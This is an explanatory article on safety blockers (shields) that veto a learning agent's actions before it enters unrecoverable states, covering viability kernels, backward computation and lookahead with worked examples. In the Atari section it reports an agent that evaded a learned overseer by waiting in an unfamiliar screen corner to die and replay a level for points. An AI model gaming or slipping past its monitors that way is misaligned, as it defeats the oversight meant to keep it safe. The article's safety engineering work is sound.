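# Blocking entry into unrecoverable states: how a safety blocker can act before the point of no return

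## States that are not yet catastrophic but can no longer be saved

In computer science and control engineering, an agent is anything that acts step by step toward a goal, such as a program playing a video game, a controller setting the fuel flow of a gas turbine, or a language model typing commands into a computer. At each step the agent is in some state, which is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In the video game Pong, the state includes the position and speed of the ball and the position of the paddle. The agent picks an action, such as moving the paddle up or down, and the state and action together determine the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. Much of the work on this subject uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward,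 and it learns to collect as much reward as it can.

Trial and error is a poor way to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable even once, because an agent without prior knowledge has to take a harmful action before it can learn to avoid it. One remedy is a blocker, a program or person that sees each action the agent proposes and can stop it before it takes effect. Each decision to stop an action is a veto, and the blocker usually substitutes another action. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs mathematically, call a blocker a shield, while control engineers tend to call it a safety filter.

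Before anyone can build a blocker, someone has to specify the catastrophe set, which contains the states that are unacceptable under any circumstances. A state outside this set is recoverable if at least one course of action from it avoids the set forever, and unrecoverable if every course of action eventually leads into the set. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour down a narrow walled lane, with a barrier twenty metres ahead. The car is undamaged, but its state is unrecoverable because good brakes need about forty metres to stop it and the walls leave no room to swerve. It has passed the point of no return, the step at which a recoverable state gives way to an unrecoverable one.

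Mathematicians call the set of all recoverable states the viability kernel. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define it in a form that reads, in words,

V = {x : some controller u keeps the system outside F at every time t},

where x is the starting state and F the catastrophe set. One good controller is enough to make a state recoverable, so a careless agent can still crash from there. But that controller has to work at every time, and ten safe steps followed by a crash do not count. It follows that a recoverable state always has at least one action leading to another recoverable state. It also follows that a system which leaves the kernel fails within finite time, whatever anyone does. Massiani and colleagues draw the consequence for blockers: keeping the agent out of F one step at a time is not enough, because the agent may reach a state where no permitted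 action remains.

### A human blocker on three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) first used a human as the blocker. A game character's death does no real harm, so they chose an event in each of three Atari games to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

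One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game frame by frame for 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher sent a safe one to the game instead ("up" in Pong), and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded every state, proposed action and human decision, then trained a neural network classifier on this data to imitate the decisions. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting some needless vetoes. The classifier then replaced the human and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

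Without oversight, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the classifier, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong classifier also worked when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the classifier reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate deaths. An earlier version failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found that it could go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. Dying at the right moment let it replay the first level for more points, and the corner looked unlike the classifier's training examples. The researchers then spent twenty minutes correcting mislabelled frames, which brought the death rate down from 0.002 to 0.0001.

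The researchers also tried penalties without vetoes, and that agent never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. Even after mastering the game, their agent kept proposing catastrophic actions about once in 100,000 frames, so the veto had to stay on permanently. The other obstacle was the human time required. The Pong overseer needed about 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one catastrophic proposal in every 166 observations, so collecting the required 120 took a little over four hours. If the agent had already been making only one such proposal per 100,000 observations, collecting 120 would have taken 110 days.

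Saunders and colleagues tested their blocker only on "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can escape by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, for example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can simply move up. Losing a point is often different, because by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, no movement will reach it, and the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. The restriction let the overseers work without any skill at the games, since they only had to notice that a catastrophe was imminent and press the other way. It also means that the results of zero catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders are evidence about a blocker that can still prevent the catastrophe at the last moment. When the state just before the catastrophe is already unrecoverable, a perfect copy of such an overseer would always veto too late.

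### The spaceship with five states

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) describes a model small enough to work through on paper. A spaceship hovers above the ground, and gravity grows stronger as it gets lower. The ship can be in one of five states, and state 5, the crash, is the only catastrophic one. At each step, the ship can use one of two levels of thrust or let itself fall.

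States 1, 2 and 3 are recoverable because from each of them at least one action keeps the ship from ever crashing. State 4 is unrecoverable, even though the ship is still intact there. If any action led back to states 1 to 3 or kept the ship at 4, state 4 would be recoverable, so all three actions must lead to state 5.

Suppose the ship has a blocker that vetoes only moves into state 5, the crash. From one of states 1 to 3, the agent proposes an action that lets the ship sink to state 4. The blocker allows it because state 4 is not a crash, but the ship is now past the point of no return. On the next step the agent proposes to fall, then weak thrust, then strong thrust, and the blocker correctly vetoes each one because all three lead to state 5. These vetoes can't save the ship, because there is no safe action left to substitute. One substitution method in the Atari experiment dealt with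 this situation by never blocking the action that the classifier scored as least dangerous, so that the agent always had a move. In state 4, that move still crashes the ship.

The fix is to veto any move into state 4 as well as state 5. This leaves one action in state 3, which must be the one that holds the ship there, since it cannot climb to 1 or 2. The blocker still looks only one step ahead, but it never runs out of permitted actions, because every state it allows has at least one action that stays inside the kernel, the set of recoverable states. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the actions it must veto, those that lead from a recoverable state out of the kernel, as the critical set. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), which uses the same spaceship example, adds that with a constraint on state and action together, the designer does not have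 to reason about whole trajectories. The difficulty is knowing the kernel beforehand. For small systems, a computer can find it by starting with all the states that have not failed and repeatedly removing those with no action that stays inside the remaining set.

Heim and colleagues also measure the safety of each state by counting the actions that keep the ship recoverable. State 3 has only one such action. An agent that always chooses it is as safe there as in state 1, but any other thrust makes the ship unrecoverable.

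### How much room the unrecoverable states take up

The five-state example has only one doomed state, but a continuous version by the same researchers has a large unrecoverable region. The ship's position s increases as it falls, reaching the ground at s = 2. Its rate of descent is 0.1 + tanh(0.75 s) − a, where the thrust a is at most 0.5. Full thrust balances gravity at s ≈ 0.565. Beyond that point the ship sinks even at full thrust, so more than 70% of the distance from s = 0 to the ground is unrecoverable. The researchers chose the numbers to make this region large, so the proportion may not be typical.

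A less contrived case comes from Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a group at the industrial company Siemens and three German universities. They simulated a gas turbine that gives more power with more fuel but develops a damaging vibration, a "humming", at high output. Fuel f lies between 0 and 1 and moves by 0.05 per step, up or down, or stays put. The new humming h is the larger of 2 × f × (old humming) and f/5. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and the turbine suffers damage when the reward drops below −1. Above half fuel the humming grows with every step. Below half fuel it dies away. Suppose the agent starts at half fuel with a humming of 0.10 and turns up the fuel at every step. The equations then give:

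| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | recoverable |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | recoverable, but only by cutting fuel at once |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | unrecoverable |
| 9 | 0.95 | 3.35 | 3.21 | unrecoverable |
| 10 | 0.95 | 6.37 | 2.08 | unrecoverable |
| 11 | 0.95 | 12.10 | −2.07 | damage |

The point of no return is step 8. Even if the agent cuts fuel at every step from then on, which is the best it can do, the fuel does not fall below one half soon enough to prevent the humming from causing damage four steps later. The reward keeps rising through step 9, so a blocker that monitored current performance would register the turbine's best performance so far. A blocker that vetoes only damaging actions would first intervene at step 11, when all three actions cause damage. Hans and colleagues say the particular difficulty of their simulation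 is that many states that look safe by their current reward can no longer be saved.

Other systems have almost no doomed states. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) studied two simplified models of a running leg on a spring. In both, the actions that avoid an immediate fall were the same, or almost the same, as those that keep the runner able to avoid falling indefinitely, except in unusual corner cases. On those models, a blocker that prevents only immediate falls would do almost as well as one that looks further ahead. The turbine differs from the runner because it has a quantity that, like momentum, keeps growing for several steps after the agent starts to correct it. The doomed region is likely to be large in a system with such a quantity.

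### Irreversible is a different property from unrecoverable

The spaceship can stay in state 3 for ever but can never return to state 1 or 2, so moving into state 3 is irreversible but safe. Much of the literature does not distinguish irreversible moves from unsafe ones. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), for instance, uses "irreversible", "unrecoverable" and "irrecoverable" for the same states, those from which the agent cannot get back to where it started.

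The confusion is understandable, because for many machines, whether they can get back is a sensible test of danger. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the examples of a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift out and a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land by switching off. Their rule is that, if someone recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy must bring it back to its home state with at least a chosen probability. They tested the rule on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5. An explorer without the rule soon got stuck in a crater. Explorers that followed the rule covered more ground and, by the paper's measure, learned over twice as much about the terrain when the required probability of return was 0.98 and about eleven times as much when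 it was 0.70. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the idea to a rover that does not know in advance which places are safe.

Eysenbach and colleagues built a working blocker from the return rule. Their agent learns two policies at the same time, one for the task and one for undoing it. Before any task action takes effect, the agent estimates how well the undoing policy could get back afterwards. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the undoing policy takes over. The blocker cut manual resets by an order of magnitude for a simulated running robot near a cliff edge, and halved them on a puck-pushing task.

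A big advantage of the return rule is that nobody has to list the catastrophes. It excludes crashes, for example, because the agent cannot return from them. But the rule can be too strict or too lenient. It is too strict when the right outcome is irreversible. In the spaceship example, a blocker that protected the way back to state 1 would forbid state 3 for no reason. One of the grid worlds in *Leave no Trace* had two goal squares, one of which the agent could not leave after entering, and the undoing policy steered it away from that one. This did no harm, since the other goal was just as good. The method assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the best outcomes, which is false for tasks that can only be completed irreversibly.

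The return rule is also too lax when the agent can still return after a catastrophe. In the Pong experiment, the paddle can enter the forbidden zone and be back at the middle of the screen moments later, so the rule would not stop the agent from entering repeatedly. The rule would likewise allow a car to hit a pedestrian if it could still drive home.

The rule that matches the definition of a recoverable state is to keep the ability to avoid the catastrophe set. It permits state 3 and forbids the Pong zone, but it doesn't protect against anything the designer forgot to declare. If the catastrophe set for the Mars rover contains only "the rover is broken", then the floor of the crater is a recoverable state, and the rule lets the rover sit there undamaged indefinitely. Heim and colleagues give a similar case, a walking robot that will never fall but has obstacles between it and its destination.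 The obvious fix is to declare "stuck" a catastrophe as well, which removes most of the disagreement between the two rules. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) in effect does this. Its blocker chooses among 20 combinations of throttle and angle of attack. It excludes those that would break a physical limit in the next step, and those that lead to a state from which no sequence of safe actions reaches the goal, even if the vehicle could keep flying safely.

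For a blocker whose job is to stop named disasters, the avoidance rule is the better foundation, with the return rule as a fallback when nobody can list the disasters. Both rules face an objection from Moldovan and Abbeel, who argue that safety is not a property of states at all. They construct a small system in which the same action in the same state belongs to one plan that meets an 80 per cent safety level and to another that is certain to end in disaster. The plans differ in how often they take the risk. Under a 90 per cent safety standard, an action with a 1 per cent chance of disaster is acceptable once, but repeating it a hundred times leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival. The objection holds for any blocker that tolerates some probability of failure. It does not hold for the spaceship or the turbine, where nothing is left to chance and classifying the states is enough to decide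 what to block.

Even without bad luck, an agent may fail to recover because it doesn't know how. Suppose a place certainly has a way back, but the agent thinks it is equally likely to lie in either of two directions. A safe course of action exists, but going there would still be reckless because the agent might choose the wrong direction. A blocker therefore needs to know how to recover, while "recoverable" in the strict sense means only that recovery is possible.

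### One idea under several names

The general theory is the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, which describes which systems can remain within given limits and from which starting points. Most later authors cite his 2011 book with Bayen and Saint-Pierre, *Viability Theory: New Directions*. Roboticists studied the complementary set, the states from which a system cannot stay within the limits. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2003) defined a state in which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, taking into account the movement of the robot and the obstacles. Five years later the Siemens group introduced its own terms, with industrial plants in mind. Reinforcement learning researchers have since adopted Aubin's terms, in the spaceship paper and its successors.

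| Field | Catastrophe set | Unrecoverable state | Recoverable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability theory, as in Massiani and colleagues | failure set | unviable state | viability kernel |
| Robot motion planning, Fraichard and Asama | collisions | inevitable collision state | no separate name |
| Plant control, Hans and colleagues | fatal transitions | supercritical state | "critical" and "safe" states |
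| Learning with resets, Eysenbach and colleagues | none declared | irreversible state (meaning no way back) | states from which a reset succeeds |
| Formal methods | unsafe states | losing state | winning region |

The words "critical" and "safe" have different meanings across these fields. Hans and colleagues call a state critical if the agent can still save it but at least one available action is ruinous, as with the turbine at step 7. *Viability of Future Actions* uses "critical" for the ruinous actions themselves. In the Siemens vocabulary, a safe state has no ruinous actions, which excludes step 7. Massiani and colleagues call the whole viability kernel the largest safe set, which includes step 7. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe" for every state that has not failed, including the turbine at step 10, and notes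 that some safe states inevitably lead to failure. Anyone who builds a blocker on a paper's list of safe states has to find out which meaning the paper uses.

The terms also differ in meaning when outcomes are random. A supercritical state is one from which no policy can guarantee that damage never happens, so a state with a tiny unavoidable risk qualifies even though it is far from unrecoverable. Eisele and colleagues use a weaker requirement, calling a state viable if some policy avoids failure over a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small risk that the designer accepts. With δ at 1 per cent, a state whose best policy fails 2 per cent of the time is unviable, although an agent following that policy would avoid failure 98 times in 100.

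## Computing the boundary from a model of the environment

The definition of the viability kernel covers every course of action over unlimited time, and no computer can try them all. For a system with finitely many states there is a much shorter route, provided that someone has written a model of it, which lists the states that can follow each action in each state. The calculation starts from the catastrophe set and works backwards:

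1. Take all the states outside the catastrophe set.
2. Find every state in this collection where no action is certain to keep the system inside the collection.
3. Remove those states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains, until a round removes nothing.

The five-state spaceship needs only one round of removals, which takes out state 4 and leaves states 1 to 3.

Most systems need more rounds, because removing one state can leave others with no safe action. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review article in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone flying over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. A southwest wind can push the drone off course, so that a move north may end in the cell to the northeast. From cell 4A, the wind can put the drone into the building in cell 5B whether it flies north or east,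 so the first round removes 4A. The second and third rounds remove cells from which the wind can force a crash in two and three steps. The efficient version of this method rechecks only states that lead into one it has just removed, and its running time is proportional to the size of the model.

The round in which a state is removed is the number of steps for which the agent can postpone the catastrophe. In a state removed in round 1, every action can end in catastrophe on the next step. In a state removed in round 5, every action can lead to a state removed in round 4 or earlier, but at least one action avoids all the states removed in rounds 1 to 3. The agent can therefore hold out until the fifth step but no longer. In the gas turbine that Hans and colleagues simulated, the equations remove the state at step 10 in round 1, the state at step 9 in round 2 and the state at step 8 in round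 4. They never remove the state at step 7. The round number falls by two between steps 8 and 9, by one because a step has passed and by one more because the fuel was turned up at step 9.

This also means that an unfinished calculation leaves some doomed states classified as safe. The collection shrinks each round, so if the calculation stops after ten rounds, the collection still contains states that are doomed in eleven steps or more.

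### Why the order of "there is" and "for every" matters

With F as the catastrophe set, the procedure in symbols is

W₀ = {x : x is not in F}

Wₖ₊₁ = {x in Wₖ : there is an action a such that, for every response e, the next state f(x, a, e) is in Wₖ}.

The response e stands for everything the agent does not control, such as the wind or an opponent's move. The procedure ends when Wₖ₊₁ equals Wₖ, and the final set is W. Researchers in formal methods describe this as a safety game, which the environment wins if the system ever enters F and the agent wins otherwise. They call W the winning region because it contains the states from which the agent can always win.

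The order of "there is an action" and "for every response" matters, as a penalty kick shows. For every shot there is a dive that saves it, but no single dive saves every shot, and the goalkeeper has to commit before knowing where the ball will go. A formula that puts "for every response" first describes an agent that can see the response before it acts. This formula removes fewer states, so a blocker built on it would let the agent enter states it could escape only by knowing the response in advance.

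Papers differ on whether the agent or the environment moves first in each step. In the drone game of Könighofer and colleagues, the agent picks a direction and then the wind acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought this method to reinforcement learning, lets the environment move first. The environment's move is an observation, such as the current water level in a tank, that shows the effect of the previous action, so in both models the agent has to act before it learns what its action will lead to. A builder can use either convention, as long as the model never gives the agent information that it will not have in practice.

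Requiring a safe action for every possible response also treats rare events the same as common ones. If the model lets a neighbouring aircraft fly in any way, the drone may have no guaranteed way to avoid it from any state, and the procedure then removes every state. The designer has to rule out some behaviour in the model or accept a small probability of failure.

### From the set to the blocker

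Once W is known, the blocker can decide by lookup. In state x, it allows action a if the next state f(x, a, e) is in W for every response e, and vetoes it otherwise. If the system starts in W, the blocker can always allow at least one action.

The same system can have many correct blockers. A blocker that never lets a tank fill beyond half its capacity prevents overflows, but it also vetoes many harmless actions. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) cite the standard result that exactly one correct blocker is the most permissive, and it allows every action that any correct blocker allows. The lookup rule is this blocker. If a correct blocker allows an action, the action can lead only to states from which that blocker can go on preventing the catastrophe. All such states are in W, so the lookup rule allows the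 action too.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove the same point by showing that every veto is necessary given only the model. For any action the blocker vetoes, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything the agent has seen so far, in which taking the action leaves some probability of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards.

The model is usually simpler than the real system, but it has to be cautious, meaning it must include everything the real system can do. It may also include things the real system cannot do, which can add needless vetoes. Leaving out something the real system can do is worse. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, since the blocker only has to work in environments that match the model. If the real pump is stronger than the modelled one, the proof no longer covers what happens. Könighofer and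 colleagues make the same point about perception. A blocker can keep the system out of the state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a camera has classified an object correctly.

### A hot-water tank that must not overflow

The water tank example in Alshiekh and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the inflow valve is open, and nothing flows in when it is closed. People draw off between 0 and 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, expressed formally as a level strictly between 0 and 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to keep the heating bill low, and it doesn't know in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

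Suppose the level is 94 litres and the agent proposes to open the valve. That level is legal, and it will still be legal a second later. But once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres come in each second while nobody draws any water. The level then goes to 96, 98 and 100, which is illegal. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres instead, the worst case is 99, and it can then close the valve in time. The computed blocker does forbid opening the valve above 93 litres.

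A blocker that checked only one step ahead would allow the valve to open at 94 and would still detect no problem at 96. At 98, two seconds after it needed to act, both options would be forbidden, because leaving the valve open may overflow the tank and closing it breaks the three-second rule.

The same reasoning gives the lower limit. A closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank may lose 3 litres, so the agent may close it at 4 litres but not at 3. The blocker vetoes closing it at 3 litres even though people may draw no water in that time, because the tank could run dry under the model.

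Without the three-second rule, opening the valve would be safe up to 97 litres, since the agent could close it again after a second. Opening it between 94 and 97 litres is off limits because of a rule about wear, even though a worn valve is a much smaller problem than a flood. The procedure treats the two alike because both are in the catastrophe set. A designer who lists a minor rule among the unacceptable outcomes also restricts what the agent can do elsewhere, and sometimes it is better to leave the rule out and let the agent's reward discourage frequent switching.

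The example also shows why the water level alone doesn't fully describe the state. At 96 litres, the tank is recoverable if the valve has been open for three seconds but not if it has been open for one. The paper's game has 602 states, roughly a hundred water levels for each of six valve conditions (open or closed, switched one, two or at least three seconds ago). Most of them are in the winning region. Computing the blocker took under a second, and agents trained with it found the best policy much sooner than agents trained without it.

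In other experiments, the blocker's model was much smaller than the agent's view. The agent in the submarine game Seaquest learned from screen images, but the blocker needed only the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board. Another blocker, for a simulated car on a 480 by 480 pixel map, tracked only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing this blocker took two seconds. The car never crashed with it, while an agent without a blocker was still crashing at the end of training.

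### Continuous systems and the value function

A car's speed and position can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot check every state one by one. Control engineers use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state a number rather than a yes-or-no answer about whether the car can still recover.

The computation begins with a margin g(x), which measures how far state x is from catastrophe and is negative inside the catastrophe set. For a car approaching a barrier, g can be the distance to the barrier. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onwards if the agent acts as well as possible and the environment responds as badly as possible. State x is recoverable if V(x) is at least zero.

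For the car, V is the distance at which it ends up after braking as hard as it can. With distance d, speed v and maximum deceleration b, this is

V = d − v²/(2b).

The car in the walled lane has 20 metres left and needs 40 to stop, so its margin is +20 metres and its value is −20 metres.

To compute V for a system without such a simple formula, engineers use the equation that it has to satisfy:

min { g(x) − V(x), max over a, min over e, of ∇V(x) · f(x, a, e) } = 0.

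Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes. Under the equation, V can never exceed the current margin, since the present moment counts too. If the worst moment still lies ahead, the best action against the worst response can at most keep V constant. In the car, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at the braking rate a, so V changes at the rate −v(1 − a/b). This is zero under full braking and negative under anything less. A blocker can therefore let the driver do anything while V is well above zero, but must require full braking when V reaches zero.

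On a grid of states with discrete time steps, the same calculation looks like the backward procedure. It starts with V₀ = g and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min { g(x), max over a, min over e, of Vₖ(next state) }.

The states where Vₖ is at least zero are exactly the set Wₖ. The maximum over actions corresponds to "there is" and the minimum over responses to "for every", in the same order.

### Why exact computation gets expensive so quickly

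The backward procedure takes time proportional to the size of the model, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points for each variable has 10,000 points for a system with two variables and a trillion for one with six. Storing one four-byte number at each of the trillion points takes four terabytes, and a seventh variable would raise this to 400 terabytes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, puts the limit of the grid method at six continuous variables. The simulated robots in the paper's own tests have more than 40.

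Brorholt and colleagues ran into this limit with only three cars driving in a line. Agents control the two rear cars, and each must keep the gap to the car ahead above 0 and below 200 metres. The front car can drive in any way. The model has five variables: three speeds and two gaps. The researchers stopped computing a single blocker for both agents after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the largest permitted gap to 50 metres, the computation took 78 minutes.

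They then gave each car its own blocker, based only on its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Computing these blockers took 3 seconds on the reduced problem. But a single car's blocker can't guarantee safety on its own, because a car can't stop the one behind from running into it, and in their model a damaged car is out of control and may hit the car in front. The researchers therefore let each car assume that the one behind has a blocker that prevents it from causing a collision. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the reasoning isn't circular. At the full 200-metre limit, a single 6.5-second calculation produced a blocker that the researchers reused for all nine agents in a line of ten cars.

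Splitting the problem makes the blockers more restrictive than a joint one, because they have to forbid manoeuvres that are safe only if two cars coordinate. The method also depends on finding suitable assumptions, which the authors call an art. Dropping variables that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, also saves computation. With such reductions, according to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle models with billions of states, but a grid with 100 points per variable exceeds that once there are five variables.

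### Kernel, winning region and backward reachable set

Papers on this subject compute sets under three names that are close enough to confuse. The same car, still at 100 kilometres an hour, shows how far apart the results can be:

| Set | Distances to the barrier that it contains |
|---|---|
| Viability kernel, normal grip | 40 m or more |
| Winning region, if the road may halve the grip | 80 m or more |
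| Backward reachable set, crash unavoidable within one second, normal grip | less than 23 m |
| Backward reachable set, crash possible at some time | every distance |

The viability kernel, as Massiani and colleagues define it, involves a controller but no opponent. The winning region also requires that the controller can stay safe whatever the environment's response, so it is the same set when each action has only one possible result and is otherwise the same size or smaller. If the environment can do harm, a builder who computes a kernel from the road's expected behaviour gets 40 metres when the safe distance is 80.

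A backward reachable set contains the states from which a system arrives at some target, here the barrier. A blocker needs the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. The set from which a crash is possible includes almost every state of a moving car, since the driver may fail to brake, so a blocker that kept out of it would forbid driving. A time limit can also leave out states from which a crash is unavoidable. For example, a car 30 metres from the barrier may be going too fast to stop in time, but if it won't hit the barrier within one second under full braking, it lies outside the one-second set. With no time limit, and with the crash unavoidable against the worst responses, the backward reachable set is everything outside the winning region, including the catastrophe set.

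Roboticists also approximate this boundary, which they describe in terms of inevitable collision states. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adapts a viability-kernel algorithm to approximate these states, first among fixed obstacles and then among moving ones. The paper describes most earlier approximations as either overly cautious or lacking proper guarantees. It also reports that permanent safety is not possible in general, though it achieves this in two special cases.

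### Tools and results in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, using these methods in reinforcement learning took a lot of manual work. The program Tempest computes blockers, but it ran from the command line, and users had to convert its output for their own learning software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) removed this obstacle with TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the interface that many reinforcement learning programs use. Before training begins, the library computes the risk of eventual catastrophe for each action in each state, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The user chooses how much risk to accept, and a threshold of zero gives an absolute blocker.

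They also released MiniGridSafe, which adds slippery floors and hostile characters to a popular collection of small grid worlds and generates the model automatically. In one of these worlds, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. With the blocker's threshold set to zero, the agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary, while an agent without a blocker kept getting caught and earned little reward. The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but in the model it always made the most harmful move. This made the blocker more cautious than necessary, but the agent still learned the task.

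The toolkit makes the calculation convenient, but outside MiniGridSafe the user still has to do the hardest part, which is writing the model in a specialised language and supplying a function that converts the agent's observations into the model's states. Tempest also lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small problems.

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* describes a more ambitious application, a simulation of hypersonic flight. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The catastrophe set contains states that exceed limits on air pressure, heating or load, or that fall outside the range from Mach 4 to Mach 15. The author divided the state space into about 10,000 cells, removed the doomed ones by the backward procedure and trained an agent on the rest. Each remaining cell allows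 between 1 and 20 of the 20 actions, with fewer near the limits. In the reported flight, the vehicle started at too steep an angle and returned to its normal range without breaking any limit.

The paper claims that this guarantees safety, but the guarantee covers only the simplified model. With four variables, 10,000 cells means about ten divisions per variable, so each cell covers a wide range of conditions. The procedure tests an action from one representative point in each cell, and from another point in the same cell, the action might lead to a cell that the procedure has removed. The fix is to treat the vehicle's exact position within the cell as part of the environment's response and to allow an action only if it is safe from every point in the cell. Alshiekh and colleagues require this kind of cautious model. This change would remove more cells, and with cells this coarse it might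 remove most of them. The calculation also leaves out gusts and model errors, and the author lists uncertainty as future work.

Oh and colleagues prove that the most permissive blocker need not make the agent worse at its task, as engineers often worry it will. They treat the blocker as part of the environment in which the agent trains. The blocker replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, so the agent can't leave the kernel. Safe actions pass through unchanged, so every safe way of doing the task remains available. The best result in this filtered environment is therefore the best that any safe agent could achieve, and a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments converges here too. As in the Pong experiment, the blocker has to stay on after training.

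The theorem has conditions, apart from some technical ones:

- The kernel contains at least one state, and all training starts inside it.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the environment's behaviour change over time.
- The blocker is perfect, meaning that it steps in if and only if an action could take the system out of the kernel, and it also stays the same over time.

The requirement that the kernel contain at least one state is strict because every outcome with a non-zero probability counts. If there is even a tiny chance, from every state, of a gust strong enough to bring the drone down, the kernel is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also concerns the limit of unlimited training, so it is consistent with the warning in Könighofer and colleagues that a restrictive blocker can slow learning, since experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent understand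 its task. The comparison is with the best safe policy, so an agent that is free to take risks may still score higher.

The requirement of a perfect blocker can rarely be met in practice, because of the limit of about six variables. Oh and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to approximate one, and tested the result on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a track without hitting anything. One version of the blocker checked an estimate of V at each step. It allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two standard training methods that had no blocker. The other version simulated the proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came to rest safely. It had no violations in any of five training runs on either task. With both versions, the agent's final score matched or exceeded those of the standard methods.

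## Choosing how far ahead the blocker looks

A blocker that has the exact set of recoverable states only needs to look one step ahead. For most systems nobody can compute that set, so builders often have the blocker predict a fixed number of steps or seconds ahead, called the lookahead. The blocker vetoes any action after which a catastrophe within that time is unavoidable. If the lookahead is too short, the blocker can let a car reach a point where braking no longer prevents a crash.

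A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary obstacle that it can't steer around. Full braking slows it by 8 m/s every second, so it takes 20/8 = 2.5 seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it covers 25 metres. The point of no return is therefore 25 metres from the obstacle.

Suppose the blocker looks 1 second ahead. It lets the driver do anything as long as full braking would still keep the car clear of the obstacle for the next second. In one second of full braking, the car slows from 20 to 12 m/s and covers 16 metres, so the blocker makes its first veto 16 metres from the obstacle. It then brakes fully, and the car hits the obstacle a second later at 12 m/s. The lead time, meaning the time from the first veto to the point of no return, is −0.45 seconds, because the car passed the point of no return 25 metres from the obstacle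 and took 0.45 seconds to cover the next 9 metres.

For a lookahead of T seconds, the same calculation puts the first veto at 20T − 4T² metres and the impact at 20 − 8T metres per second:

| Lookahead | First veto | Lead time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 9 m | −0.80 s | 16 m/s |
| 1 s | 16 m | −0.45 s | 12 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 21 m | −0.20 s | 8 m/s |
| 2 s | 24 m | −0.05 s | 4 m/s |
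| 2.5 s or more | 25 m | 0 | no impact |

With a lookahead of 2 seconds, the veto comes only one metre too late, but the car still crashes. A lookahead longer than 2.5 seconds makes no difference, because the car has stopped by then. The 2.5-second figure applies only at this speed. At 30 m/s the car needs 3.75 seconds and 56.25 metres to stop, so a blocker with a 2.5-second lookahead would wait until 50 metres remained and let the car crash at 10 m/s. The builder has to choose the lookahead for the highest speed and the worst road the car may meet, and add any delay before the brakes act.

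### When a fixed lookahead is enough

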